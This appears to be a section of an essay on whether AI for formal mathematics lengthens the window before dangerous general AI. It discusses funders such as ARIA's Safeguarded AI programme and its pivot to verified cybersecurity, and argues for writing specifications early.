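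A longer window requires an earlier F or a later G. Suppose a research programme brings formal mathematics forward by a months, but its discoveries also bring dangerous general AI forward by b months. The window then changes by

a − b

With a = 12 and b = 4, the programme lengthens the window by eight months. With a = 12 and b = 15, the programme shortens the window by three months, even though it met all its goals.

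In his 2020 plan, Szegedy expected formal mathematics to lead to general reasoning. If he was right, b could be large. According to Marblestone, Harmonic raised money on the similar prospect that learning mathematics would also make an AI reason better in other areas.

When general models do the formalizing, the date when AI routinely formalizes research mathematics and the date when it becomes dangerous depend largely on the same progress. If models that have mastered formal mathematics would need another three years to become dangerous at the current pace, doubling the pace would bring routine formalization sooner but cut that window to 18 months. Slowing general progress would lengthen the window but also delay the proofs.

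*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* ends with four considerations about whether people should work on mathematical AI. The first is that skill at mathematics might transfer to other abilities. Hilton thinks this is quite possible, but expects transfer to matter less as systems come to depend on intuitions about specialist areas of mathematics. Such skill seems to transfer only a little, at least in people.

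Hilton's second consideration is that work on mathematics makes it easier to develop other AI abilities, because it leads to general discoveries about machine learning and brings prestige and publicity. He thinks AI companies probably prioritized mathematics mainly for this reason and because it is tractable. This benefit belongs in b, and a company can't easily stop its language team from using what its mathematics team has learned. But other work on AI capabilities has much the same effect, so this consideration gives little reason to choose one kind of capabilities work over another.

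The third consideration, differential progress, favours mathematics the most. Hilton expects mathematical AI to help defence more than the average technology does, for example through formal verification, and to speed up alignment theory. Verification should help defence because a defender has to remove every mistake in a program, while an attacker needs only one, and a proof covers every case that the specification describes.

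The fourth is replaceability. Companies and researchers have strong incentives to build mathematical AI, so one more person makes little difference, good or bad. If someone's work would bring F forward by a month, but others would have done nine-tenths of it at the same time, that person really brings F forward by only three days.

Overall, Hilton found work on mathematical AI "mildly preferable" to other work on AI capabilities. He would not recommend it as a first choice to most people with the right skills, unless they had already decided to work on capabilities. Later events support his point about replaceability more clearly than his point about differential progress. Several well-funded companies were soon competing to formalize famous theorems, but there is much less evidence that their proofs have made anyone safer.

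### What the funders did

Some funders have tried to speed up mathematical AI. In late 2024, Renaissance Philanthropy and the trading firm XTX Markets launched the AI for Math Fund to pay for tools, data and other resources that researchers could share. In 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, started expMath, a programme to develop an AI co-author that can help mathematicians by breaking problems into lemmas and proving them. Both were meant mainly to advance mathematics, and neither seems to have been designed to make use of the time before dangerous AI arrives.

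The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) came much closer to the strategy. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first, had £59 million to develop mathematical safety guarantees for powerful AI. ARIA planned to give £18 million of this to a single organization that would adapt machine learning to the programme's needs. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under such guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its output.

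In late 2025 the agency cancelled the £18 million award shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains the decision. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive by default. By the time a colleague asked why they didn't simply stop, he had already concluded that the agency would probably not select any team.

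This is an example of replaceability, because a public agency that had planned to pay for a specialised ability decided that companies would supply it anyway, and moved the money to work they seemed less likely to do. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that the £18 million went to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. She took over as programme director and also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

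The new plan depends much less on a window. One early idea was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the open internet instead of dedicated wires. A precedent is HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew. Proofs for larger systems used to take too much labour, but AI has reduced the amount needed.

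Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and the assumptions around them as AI takes over the proofs. Part of the money therefore goes to tools that help people state what they want and look for cases they have overlooked. She lists as an unsolved problem that AI's usefulness still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is, even if nobody trusts it blindly. A kernel can catch a bad proof, but a person has to notice if an AI helping to write a specification leaves out an important case.

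ARIA's plan could also speed up general AI. The agency intends to publish its tools so that AI companies can train models on tasks such as verifying a firewall, which it describes as good for both sides. Models that can write verified software would be useful, but the training might also improve their general reasoning, which is b in the formula above. ARIA doesn't estimate how large b would be.

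### Does formal mathematics matter much for AI risk?

Dickson concludes that people who want to deal with the most serious AI threats should look beyond formal verification. He accepts that AI will help with proofs, but he thinks that modelling the world and writing specifications are harder, and that AI will transform those only once it is superintelligent, which would be too late. Hatfield-Dodds is more sympathetic to formal verification and wants it to be one of several approaches, but he denies that verified tools can replace work on the safety of general AI. Even a system that only gives advice can become an agent if someone writes a short loop that carries out whatever it recommends.

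Both arguments are strong against the claim that proofs will guarantee that a general AI behaves well in the open world. They are much weaker against verified infrastructure, which both critics support in some form. Dickson thinks code verification will be important for the software that runs power plants and water treatment. Dalrymple and colleagues think verified cybersecurity and remote off switches may be feasible even if their most ambitious proposals fail. The two sides disagree more about how much safety these systems would provide than about what to build next.

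Hilton works on alignment theory and expects mathematical AI to help with it. But in 2026 he wrote that the future of human mathematics was not the most pressing problem AI posed, and that it was unclear whether people could stay in control of superhuman AI at all. Faster proofs would help people stay in control only if someone worked out what needed to be proved.

### What the forecasts are still good for

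People can use forecasts of formalization to decide when to start on the slow parts of verification. In the grid example, the best time to start on the specification was three years before F. Someone who took Tao's estimate of about 2029 as the date for F would have started in 2026, when AI could already do much of the proving. Finishing the specification two years late is worse than finishing it two years early, because the old software stays in use for two more years, whereas an early specification may just need some updating. It therefore makes sense to start earlier than the median forecast suggests, particularly since many of the forecasts were too late.

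Funding people who can write and review specifications is probably a better investment now than funding another prover. So is funding the work of choosing which software to verify first and persuading its owners to replace it. AI can help with all of this, but much of the delay comes from the time people need to understand a system and agree on what it should do.

Progress in formal mathematics suggests that AI may also improve quickly in other fields where results are easy to check. The most worrying example is hacking, because an attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked. If Lean's ability to check proofs was a reason to expect AI to become good at them early, this quick feedback was a reason to expect AI to become good at hacking at around the same time. Ammann cites AI's growing ability to attack computers as a reason to hurry with verification. Defenders were never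 likely to have long to verify software with AI provers before AI became good at attacking it, so the best preparation was to have the specifications written before the provers were ready.

The warning applies less to fields where feedback is slow. Finding out whether a new pathogen spreads, for example, requires laboratory work that a proof checker can't replace, so a sudden advance in formal proof is weak evidence of how soon AI could design such a pathogen.
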